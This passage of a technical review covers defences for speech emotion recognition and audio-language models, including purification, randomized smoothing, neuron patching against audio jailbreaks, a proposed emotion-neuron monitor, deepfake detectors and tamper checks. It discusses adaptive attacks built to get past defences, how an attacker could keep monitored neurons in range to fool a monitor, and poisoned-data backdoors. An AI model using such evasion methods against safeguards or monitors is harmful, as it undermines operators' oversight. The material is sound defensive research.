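A bigger problem is that nobody designed these disturbances to mislead the recogniser. The GAN also trained on the three kinds of noise it later had to remove. The experiment shows that a network can learn to remove familiar background noise, which is useful, but it gives little evidence of how well the GAN would handle an alteration that an attacker designed to get past it.

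### Purification

Later defences of this type, known as purification, are meant to remove alterations they were not trained on. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which adds a little random noise to each recording to drown out the alteration. A diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise in small steps, then restores the speech.

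Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on spoken-digit recognition using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises each alteration against the defence and classifier together. After 100 attack steps, simple defences such as smoothing and filtering left accuracy at 1% or less. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 71% for the type of alteration used in training and 65% for another type. AudioPure kept it at 84% for both, and lowered accuracy on unaltered speech only from 100% to 97%.

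Too much purification can reduce accuracy. Against small alterations, one step of noise and restoration left accuracy at 94%, but ten steps left it at 67% because they erased part of the speech. Against alterations eight times larger, one step gave no protection, while five steps left accuracy at 69%. The right number of steps may be harder to find for emotion recognition than for digit recognition, because recognising emotion can depend heavily on a tremor or a breathy voice, which hardly affects digit recognition.

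The most recent comparison concerns speaker verification, in which software decides whether two recordings come from the same person. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced AudioPure's random noise with noise that a network adapts to each recording. They describe AudioPure as a defence for emotion classification, but Wu and colleagues tested it on spoken commands. The table gives equal error rates in per cent (lower is better), measured at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people at the same rate.

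| Defence | Unaltered speech | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – |
| Random noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

Plain random noise works as well as AudioPure against an attacker who ignores the defence. Bai and colleagues conclude that the noise provides most of the protection and that the slow restoration step is largely unnecessary. But in their adaptive test, where the attacker takes the defence into account, random noise alone fails four times as often as AudioPure. Either restoration helps, or it only makes the attacker's calculation harder, in which case a better attack could make AudioPure fail as often as noise alone.

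Learned noise is fast enough for live voice chat. It takes about 14 milliseconds per second of speech, including verification, compared with 50 for AudioPure. But a speaker's identity and emotion depend on different cues, so an operator would need an adaptive test on emotional speech before assuming the same results for SER.

### Voting over noisy copies

Unlike adversarial training and purification, randomised smoothing offers a guarantee. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small alteration has little effect on the result because the random noise is much larger.

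Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large an alteration the vote can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*₂ the probability for the runner-up. No alteration whose overall size (L2 norm) is below the certified radius *R* can change the answer:

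*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of the distribution lies. For σ = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1:

*R* = 0.125 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.32

If the result of the vote is "angry", it will stay "angry" after any change smaller than 0.32. The certificate does not show that "angry" is correct. The system estimates the two probabilities from a limited number of copies, so it uses cautious bounds, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

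More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021), which applied smoothing to speaker recognition, treats tolerance of random noise as the main requirement. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed photograph classifier was right 67% of the time at σ = 0.25 but only 44% at σ = 1. Wu and colleagues smoothed their digit recogniser with σ = 0.5 and used AudioPure to clean the noisy copies. It classified only 45% of clips correctly with any certificate, and 13% with a radius of 1.5.

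Randomized smoothing is also slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. Certifying a clip with 10,000 noisy copies requires running the classifier 10,000 times.

### Why a certificate does not cover a converted voice

Whether a radius of 0.32 is large depends on the scale of the recording. The figures for one-second speech clips in Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, imply an overall size of about 126 per clip. On that scale, a change of 0.32 is 52 decibels quieter than the speech. Mousavi and colleagues used attacks 30 decibels quieter than the speech, which would have a size of about 4, more than 12 times the radius.

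More noise could in principle close this gap, but the amount needed would be intolerable. With 10,000 copies and the confidence level that Park and colleagues chose, the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, even if every copy gets the same label. A radius of 4 would need a σ of about 1.25, making the noise louder than the speech. Park and colleagues used much quieter noise, and their certificates typically cover changes 66 to 91 decibels below the signal.

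They also warn that a certificate applies only to the representation that received the noise. If the system adds noise to a spectrogram, the guarantee covers changes to the spectrogram but gives no comparable limit for changes to the waveform, which the attacker controls.

Emotional voice conversion changes a recording by far more than any such radius. It alters pitch, timing and voice quality, so the new waveform no longer lines up with the old one. Two unrelated waveforms of size 126 typically differ by about 126 × √2, or 178, which is more than 500 times the certified radius. Even a delay of a few thousandths of a second, which barely affects what people hear, can put a recording outside the radius because it can change nearly every amplitude value by a large amount.

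*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have certified regions of other shapes, so a guarantee against some changes of pitch or timing may be possible. But a guarantee against all emotional conversion would be a mistake, because the recogniser would have to keep the old label even when listeners hear a different emotion.

### Combining several signals

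An operator can also check one signal against another. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two such checks for speech recognition. One runs several recognisers on the same audio and compares their results. The other transcribes parts of a recording separately and compares those transcripts with the transcript of the whole.

These checks work because a recording usually has one correct transcript, so a mismatch is suspicious. They suit emotion less well because listeners often disagree about the emotion in natural speech, so two good recognisers will disagree too. A speaker can also start a sentence calmly and end it angrily, in which case the parts should differ from the whole.

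A second recogniser still helps if it fails on different recordings. In the transfer tests by Chang and colleagues, alterations built on wav2vec 2.0 fooled it 76% of the time and WavLM 52% of the time. If both rates applied to the same clips, between 28% and 52% of the clips would fool both recognisers, and fewer would get the same wrong label from both. But an attacker with copies of both models can design an alteration against the pair. The recognisers should therefore differ in training data and design, and the operator should test them together.

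Comparing the transcript with the tone seems more promising, because an alteration that hides anger in the voice may leave angry words intact. But people often produce the same mismatch naturally. "Well done" in a contemptuous voice is sarcasm, friends insult each other cheerfully, and some people make threats very quietly. Recognisers also make more mistakes when voice and words conflict, and those mistakes create apparent mismatches that are not in the speech.

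A mismatch between a clip's words and tone is weak evidence of an attack when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have altered 10 of 10,000 clips, and that words and tone disagree in 80% of the altered clips and 5% of the others. The check would flag 8 altered clips and about 500 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged clips would be attacks. That is about 16 times the rate among all clips, which is only 0.1%. An attacker who converts the voice and also chooses mild words would not trigger the check.

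A mismatch is therefore a better reason to treat the emotion as unknown than to accuse anyone of manipulation. Another possible reason to treat it as unknown is a large change in the score after purification. In speaker verification, Bai and colleagues found that such a change identified up to 96.6% of altered recordings while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine ones. They did not report testing this against an attacker who tries to keep the score steady.

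Attackers can deliberately make a recogniser abstain, so abstention must not exempt a remark from moderation. If the system treats an unknown emotion as calm, confusing the recogniser helps an attacker as much as fooling it. Treating an unknown emotion as anger, however, punishes people with unusual voices. A sensible compromise is to decide from the words where they are clear and send the rest to a person. In the invented scoring example from the discussion of moderation, only remarks with borderline text scores would need human review when the emotion is uncertain.

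Reviewers also need to hear a small random sample of the clips the system passed, because flagged clips and user complaints alone cannot show how much abuse it misses.

The easiest measure is never to act on detected emotion alone. This limits what an attacker gains by fooling the recogniser, whether with converted voices or adversarial noise, although it does not make the recogniser harder to fool. It also protects people whose emotions the recogniser misjudges when there is no attack.

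### How to judge a defence

Claims of robustness should be based on tests with adaptive attacks, because a test in which the attacker ignores the defence can be badly misleading. Bai and colleagues' random-noise defence looked excellent until the attacker took it into account. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

Attacks used to test defences also have to run long enough to show how the defences differ. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy after ten attack steps was 89% with AudioPure and 86% with adversarial training. After 100 steps, it was 84% and 71%.

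Different attacks fool a recogniser on different clips, so evaluators should count the clips it still classifies correctly under every attack. If one attack succeeds on clips 1 and 2 out of four, and another on clips 2 and 3, each leaves accuracy at 50%, but the recogniser classifies only one clip in four correctly under both. With Mousavi and colleagues' stabilised encoder and wider margins, the strongest single attack left emotion accuracy at 32.1%, and the recogniser classified 29.6% of clips correctly under all four attacks.

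Average accuracy can also hide poor results on the emotion that matters most. An accuracy under attack of about 39% could mean 95% for neutral, 30% for happiness, 25% for sadness and 5% for anger, which would leave a moderator that looks for anger with almost no protection. Hoedt and colleagues saw signs that some emotions in music are easier to disturb than others. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of synthetic speech, reports that their robustness varies between emotional states. Mousavi and colleagues give only overall accuracy for their four emotions, and all of their emotional speech is in English. A platform that serves many countries would need results for each language, since a defence may remove cues that matter more in one language than in another.

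Every report of accuracy under attack should also give accuracy on unaltered speech, because most users never attack the system. If one clip in 1,000 is an attack, then at the rates in Mousavi and colleagues' tests, full adversarial training would add about 49 errors on the other 999 clips and prevent, on average, 0.4 of an error on the attacked one. The added and prevented errors balance only when attackers have altered about 11% of the clips. This count treats all errors as equally serious, but an operator may reasonably accept many small mistakes to stop one persistent abuser. If emotion has little weight in the final decision, however, the operator may do better to keep the recogniser that is more accurate on unaltered speech and rely on the other signals.

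## Detecting manipulation from activations, audio and model files

An operator can also look for signs of tampering in the model's internal activity, the recording or the model's files. Most attackers control only the recording, so a defender who can see inside the model has more information than they do.

### Repairing activations while the model runs

Neuron-level defence has a precedent in work on jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Small alterations to a spoken request can have this effect. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neurons that such alterations disturb most and changed those neurons' values while the model was running.

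To find them, the researchers compared each neuron's values on the altered recording, *a*′, with its values on the clean original, *a*, over all *L* positions in the sequence:

sensitivity = (1/*L*) Σ |*a*′ₜ − *a*ₜ|

They selected the most sensitive 0.1% to 20% of neurons and tried three repairs. *Patching* replaces each selected neuron's value with its value from a clean version of the recording. *Pruning* sets the value to zero, and *bias addition* adds 1 to it. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio. The usefulness score is GPT-4's rating of the model's answers to ordinary questions about speech, sounds and music. Emotion accuracy is measured on unaltered clips from MELD.

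| Defence | Attacks stopped (%) | Usefulness (1–10) | Emotion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 | 27.36 |
| White noise added to the recording | 97.6 | 5.96 | 24.71 |
| Denoising the recording | 99.2 | 6.28 | 25.71 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9 | 6.41 | 25.06 |
| Patching 5% of language model neurons | 96.3 | 6.80 | 27.24 |
| Patching 20% of language model neurons | 99.1 | 6.83 | 26.55 |
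| Pruning 20% of language model neurons | 90.4 | 5.64 | – |

Patching the language model barely affects its usefulness and lowers emotion accuracy by less than a percentage point, although accuracy was only 27% to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Transcription gets slightly worse, with the word error rate on clean read speech rising from 2.64% to 3.15% when 5% of the neurons are patched. The larger drawback is computing time, because the method triples the computation needed to run the model and also requires denoising software.

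The success rates are less convincing than they look, because the researchers measured them by patching in values from the original clean recording, which a real defender never has. Qwen2-Audio refused every clean request, so restoring enough clean values almost guarantees a refusal. The researchers measured usefulness with values from a denoised recording, which is what a real operator would have to use. Nobody has therefore shown that a single version of the defence achieves both the success rates and the usefulness results in the table. One version may well come close, since denoising alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks.

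Djanibekov and colleagues also count gibberish as safe when they measure success. By this measure, adding 1 to 0.1% of the encoder's neurons stopped 99.7% of attacks, but it also raised the word error rate to 86%, so the model could hardly have understood the requests. They acknowledge this problem, so they report usefulness separately.

They also argue that weaker attackers need no separate test, because the attacker in their experiments had full access to the model. But they report no attack designed to get past the defence, and defences against altered speech have failed badly when faced with such attacks.

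The same repair might help an emotion recogniser. It would not need a list of emotion neurons, because it selects neurons by their sensitivity to the alteration. The emotion results so far cover only unaltered speech, so an experiment would need to test whether patching restores the label "angry" after an alteration has removed it.

### Watching the emotion neurons

A defender could also use the emotion neurons as an alarm. What follows is a proposal that no published study appears to have tested.

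The operator would first record how often the model's anger neurons fire on ordinary clips. For a set of *n* neurons and a clip with *T* positions, the firing level is

*A* = (number of positive gate values in the set) / (*n* × *T*)

The operator would then compare each new clip with normal clips that received the same answer from the model, whose firing levels have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

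*z* = (*A* − μ) / σ

A large positive or negative *z* means the neurons' activity does not fit the model's answer. As a second check, a separate classifier with a different speech encoder would label the emotion in the voice. In the invented example below, anger firing averages 0.30 for clips the model labels neutral and 0.38 for those it labels angry, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both. The monitor raises an alarm if *z* is above 2 or below −2, or if the classifier's label differs from the model's.

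| Invented clip | Model's answer | Anger firing | *z* | Separate classifier | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm remark | Neutral | 0.31 | 0.3 | Calm | No |
| Angry voice, crude alteration | Neutral | 0.39 | 3.0 | Angry | Yes |
| Angry voice, alteration that also quiets the neurons | Neutral | 0.30 | 0.0 | Angry | Yes |
| Calm voice, angry words | Anger | 0.38 | 0.0 | Calm | Yes |
| Angry voice converted to calm | Neutral | 0.30 | 0.0 | Calm | No |

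The fourth clip is a false alarm. Such false alarms are common because LALMs rely on words while the classifier relies mainly on sound. The monitor misses the fifth clip because emotional voice conversion produces speech that actually sounds calm.

The second clip depends on the assumption that the anger neurons respond to the speech, so that they keep firing when an alteration later in the model changes the answer. This assumption may be false. If the neurons instead reflect the model's choice of answer, their activity will match even a wrong answer, and the monitor will never detect a conflict. The experiments so far have not settled which is the case.

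It is also unclear whether the signal is steady enough to use on a single clip, because the published firing rates are averages over many clips. Suppose a gate fires at 42% of positions in angry speech and 30% in happy speech. On one clip with 75 positions, chance alone would shift its rate by about 6 points, half the difference between the two emotions. Averaging over thousands of gates reduces this error, but gates that respond to the same voice will tend to rise and fall together, which limits the reduction. Normal ranges will probably also differ between languages and microphones, since Zhao and colleagues attributed at least 41% of the emotion-related variation in firing in the August study to the particular language or collection.

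An attacker with a copy of the whole system could design a recording that changes the answer while keeping the anger neurons within their normal range and the classifier in agreement. Keeping the anger neurons in range may not be very hard, because they account for only part of the model's emotion recognition and the alteration can act through other neurons. A list of emotion neurons would clearly help this attacker, because it would show which activations to keep in range.

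An operator could make this harder by keeping the set of monitored neurons private. Searches on different recordings select largely different neurons with similar effects, so an attacker who repeated the search on other clips would find only part of the operator's set. But the attacker might not need the exact set if keeping one group of anger neurons steady also keeps the others steady.

### Detectors of altered emotional speech

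In the August paper, Zhao and colleagues ask for detectors of manipulated emotional content, but existing detectors are built for a slightly different task, distinguishing genuine recordings from those produced by software. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech. Guessing would give 50%.

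Zhao, Yi and colleagues (2022) introduced the first dataset made for this purpose in *EmoFake*. (Yan Zhao is not the Xiutian Zhao of the emotion-neuron studies.) They made the fakes by running recordings from ESD through seven emotional voice converters. Two converters produced the training fakes and the other five produced the test fakes, so every detector was tested on converters it had not seen. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for English speech. The last two columns break down the results after training on EmoFake.

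| Detector | Trained on ordinary fakes | Trained on EmoFake | Sequence-to-sequence converter | Four other converters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 13.93 | 6.16 | 10.60 | 2.73–9.98 |
| RawNet2 | 26.54 | 7.92 | 16.80 | 0.01–6.97 |
| SENet | 45.03 | 18.25 | 49.12 | 3.08–7.93 |
| ResNet34 | 25.21 | 16.90 | 46.37 | 2.25–3.13 |
| AASIST | 9.83 | 3.65 | 8.65 | 0.00–1.31 |

Training on converted speech helped every detector here, but mostly against converters similar to those in the training data. Both training converters and the four in the last column use generative adversarial networks. The remaining converter works differently, and two detectors did little better than chance on its output. On Chinese speech, the same training raised AASIST's error slightly, from 9.50% to 11.32%. The test also covers little of what matters for moderation, because all its fakes started as sad speech and none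 turned anger into calm.

More recent fakes are harder to detect than those in *EmoFake*. *Can Emotion Fool Anti-spoofing?* (2025) added emotional speech from newer text-to-speech systems and found that existing detectors were unreliable on it, with performance that varied across emotions. *AffectDF* then combined 21 generators, 14 of which appear only in the test set. The detector XLSR-Mamba, trained on ordinary fakes, had an error rate of 0.69% on EmoFake and 29.78% on AffectDF. The lowest error rate of any detector on AffectDF was 12.49%. Asking a large audio-language model (LALM) whether a clip is fake worked poorly, with an error rate of 45% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

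The collection also includes about 56,000 clips that researchers made by steering emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, the kind of content the August paper warns about. The overall error rates combine these clips with all the others, so they do not show whether steering makes a fake harder to detect.

Training on the emotional fakes in *AffectDF* did not reliably help. The detector that had reached an error rate of 12.49% after training on a large general collection had one of 48.14% after training on the emotional one. After the same emotional training, the five conventional detectors had error rates of 43% to 65% on older benchmarks of ordinary fakes. The researchers conclude that current detectors learn the quirks of particular generators rather than general signs of synthesis. The training data may have encouraged this, since a single model, Qwen2.5-Omni, produced 78% of the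 fake clips, and all the data came from four speakers.

Fake neutral speech may be especially hard to catch. After training on the general collection, four of the five detectors had their highest error rate on neutral clips, and the fifth did almost as badly on neutral clips as on happy ones. This helps someone who hides anger by making their speech sound neutral.

### When a speaker's emotion changes mid-sentence

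People often change emotion while they are talking, and newer speech generators can imitate this. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (Chen and Koppisetti, 2026) compares clips with one steady emotion to clips in which the emotion changes. Both researchers work for Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, but their results reflect poorly on detectors in general.

Each detector kept a threshold set on steady speech, as it would with an operator. On fakes modelled on online videos, a change of emotion raised all seven detectors' miss rates by 9.7 to 25.3 percentage points. On genuine speech from IEMOCAP, it raised two detectors' false alarm rates by 18.6 and 24.4 points. Most of the detectors already did worse than guessing on the IEMOCAP material, so the rise in false alarms is better evidence of how emotion affects their scores than of how a good detector would perform.

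The same two detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, rated genuine speech as most likely to be fake when the speaker became more agitated. AASIST's estimated odds that the speech was fake rose about ninefold on average as agitation increased. The detectors could therefore mistake an angry player's real voice for a fake.

The equal error rate can hide such problems because its threshold can change from one test to the next. In a controlled test where the same speakers read the same sentences, one detector's equal error rate rose by 1.1 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. When the threshold was fixed, the share of fakes the detector missed rose by 6.8 points. Chen and Koppisetti suggest training detectors on genuine and fake speech that both include changes of emotion.

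*Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2026) compares genuine and converted versions of individual speech sounds instead of whole clips, but its data come from only two speakers and two of the older EmoFake converters.

### Provenance marks

A valid provenance mark is good evidence of where audio came from, however emotional the speech sounds. The developer of a speech generator can put an inaudible watermark in everything the generator produces, or recording software can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits.

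A missing mark proves very little, because most genuine recordings have none and people who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Compression or re-recording may also remove it. In live voice chat, the platform's software could sign the audio it receives from the microphone, but if a voice converter processes the audio first, the software will sign the converted voice.

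Even a mark that perfectly identified synthetic speech would not identify abuse. Many players use voice changers for fun or to protect their privacy, and some people use a synthesiser because they cannot speak otherwise, so a platform that punished all synthetic speech would also punish these users.

### Most alarms are false

A detector that screens all the speech on a platform has to work when hardly any of it is altered. Suppose 1 clip in 10,000 is altered, and the detector catches 95% of altered clips and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In a million clips, it would catch 95 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flag 9,999 genuine ones, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

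In general, if *r* is the share of altered clips, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Most of the detectors described above would, at their equal error rates, raise more false alarms than this hypothetical detector. The next table applies two of those rates to the same million clips.

| Detector | Altered clips caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real (%) |
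|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94 |
| AASIST, at its EmoFake error rate | 96 | 36,496 | 0.26 |
| Best detector, at its *AffectDF* error rate | 88 | 124,888 | 0.07 |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more fakes. To still catch 95 fakes and have half its alarms be real, the hypothetical detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 genuine clips.

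If a second check on the flagged clips had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would keep 90 of the 95 real alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the errors will overlap, because the same agitated voice or poor microphone can mislead both detectors. The same problem affects a monitor of emotion neurons, whatever its accuracy turns out to be.

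Detectors are much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If 1 in 10 of the recordings that users submit with complaints is altered, 91% of the hypothetical detector's alarms on them will be correct. An operator would therefore do better to run it on disputed recordings than on every conversation.

### Tampered model files

Checking a model file is easier because an operator can compare it with an exact reference. This check matters because an insider or supplier who can alter the model does not need to alter any audio.

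A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single model weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern hash function. The operator compares the hash of the downloaded file with the one the developer published. An attacker who controls a web page that hosts both the file and the hash can replace both, so the operator should get the hash through another trusted route or check the developer's digital signature. Operators who retrain or compress a model also need to record a new hash after each authorised change.

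A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer released, not that the model is sound or that the software running it is unaltered. An insider who set the gates of emotion neurons to zero while the model was running, as the researchers did, would leave the file's hash unchanged, so the operator must also verify the program code and its settings.

Tests of the running system can detect manipulation that a hash check misses, if they report accuracy for each emotion. The table starts from invented values with the same average as the real model's, and applies the changes that deactivation caused in Qwen2.5-Omni in the January study.

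| Emotion | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 50.00 | 36.50 | −13.50 |
| Happiness | 48.00 | 49.75 | +1.75 |
| Neutral | 60.00 | 61.75 | +1.75 |
| Sadness | 45.00 | 46.75 | +1.75 |
| Surprise | 28.00 | 29.75 | +1.75 |
| Average | 46.20 | 44.90 | −1.30 |

The model has lost more than a quarter of its ability to recognise anger, but its average has fallen by only 1.3 points:

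(−13.5 + 4 × 1.75) / 5 = −1.3

With 200 test clips per emotion, chance typically shifts the average by about 1.6 points, so a new test could easily miss the drop. For anger alone, chance typically shifts the result by about 3.5 points, so a drop of 13.5 would stand out.

The average is even more misleading on real traffic, where anger is less common. If 5% of clips are angry and the other changes stay the same, overall accuracy rises by about 1 point after the tampering, so an operator who watched only that number would think the system had improved.

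A more sensitive test uses the same clips every time. If the model always chooses its most likely answer, as the models in the August study did, an untouched copy should repeat its earlier answers, apart from rare differences due to hardware. Even a few unexpected changes are worth investigating, especially if most of them involve one emotion. The operator should keep these clips private so that nobody can prepare a tampered model to pass the test.

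The operator could also compare the emotion neurons' activity on these clips. A gate set to zero is never positive, so its firing rate drops to zero. Steering doesn't change the gate's own firing rate, because multiplying a positive value by 1.5 leaves it positive, so a check for steering has to compare the size of the values too. The check should also run on separate, trusted software, since someone who controls the model's software could make that software report normal values.

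Poisoned training data can give a model a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular sound or phrase. A model with such a fault can still match its published hash and pass all these tests.
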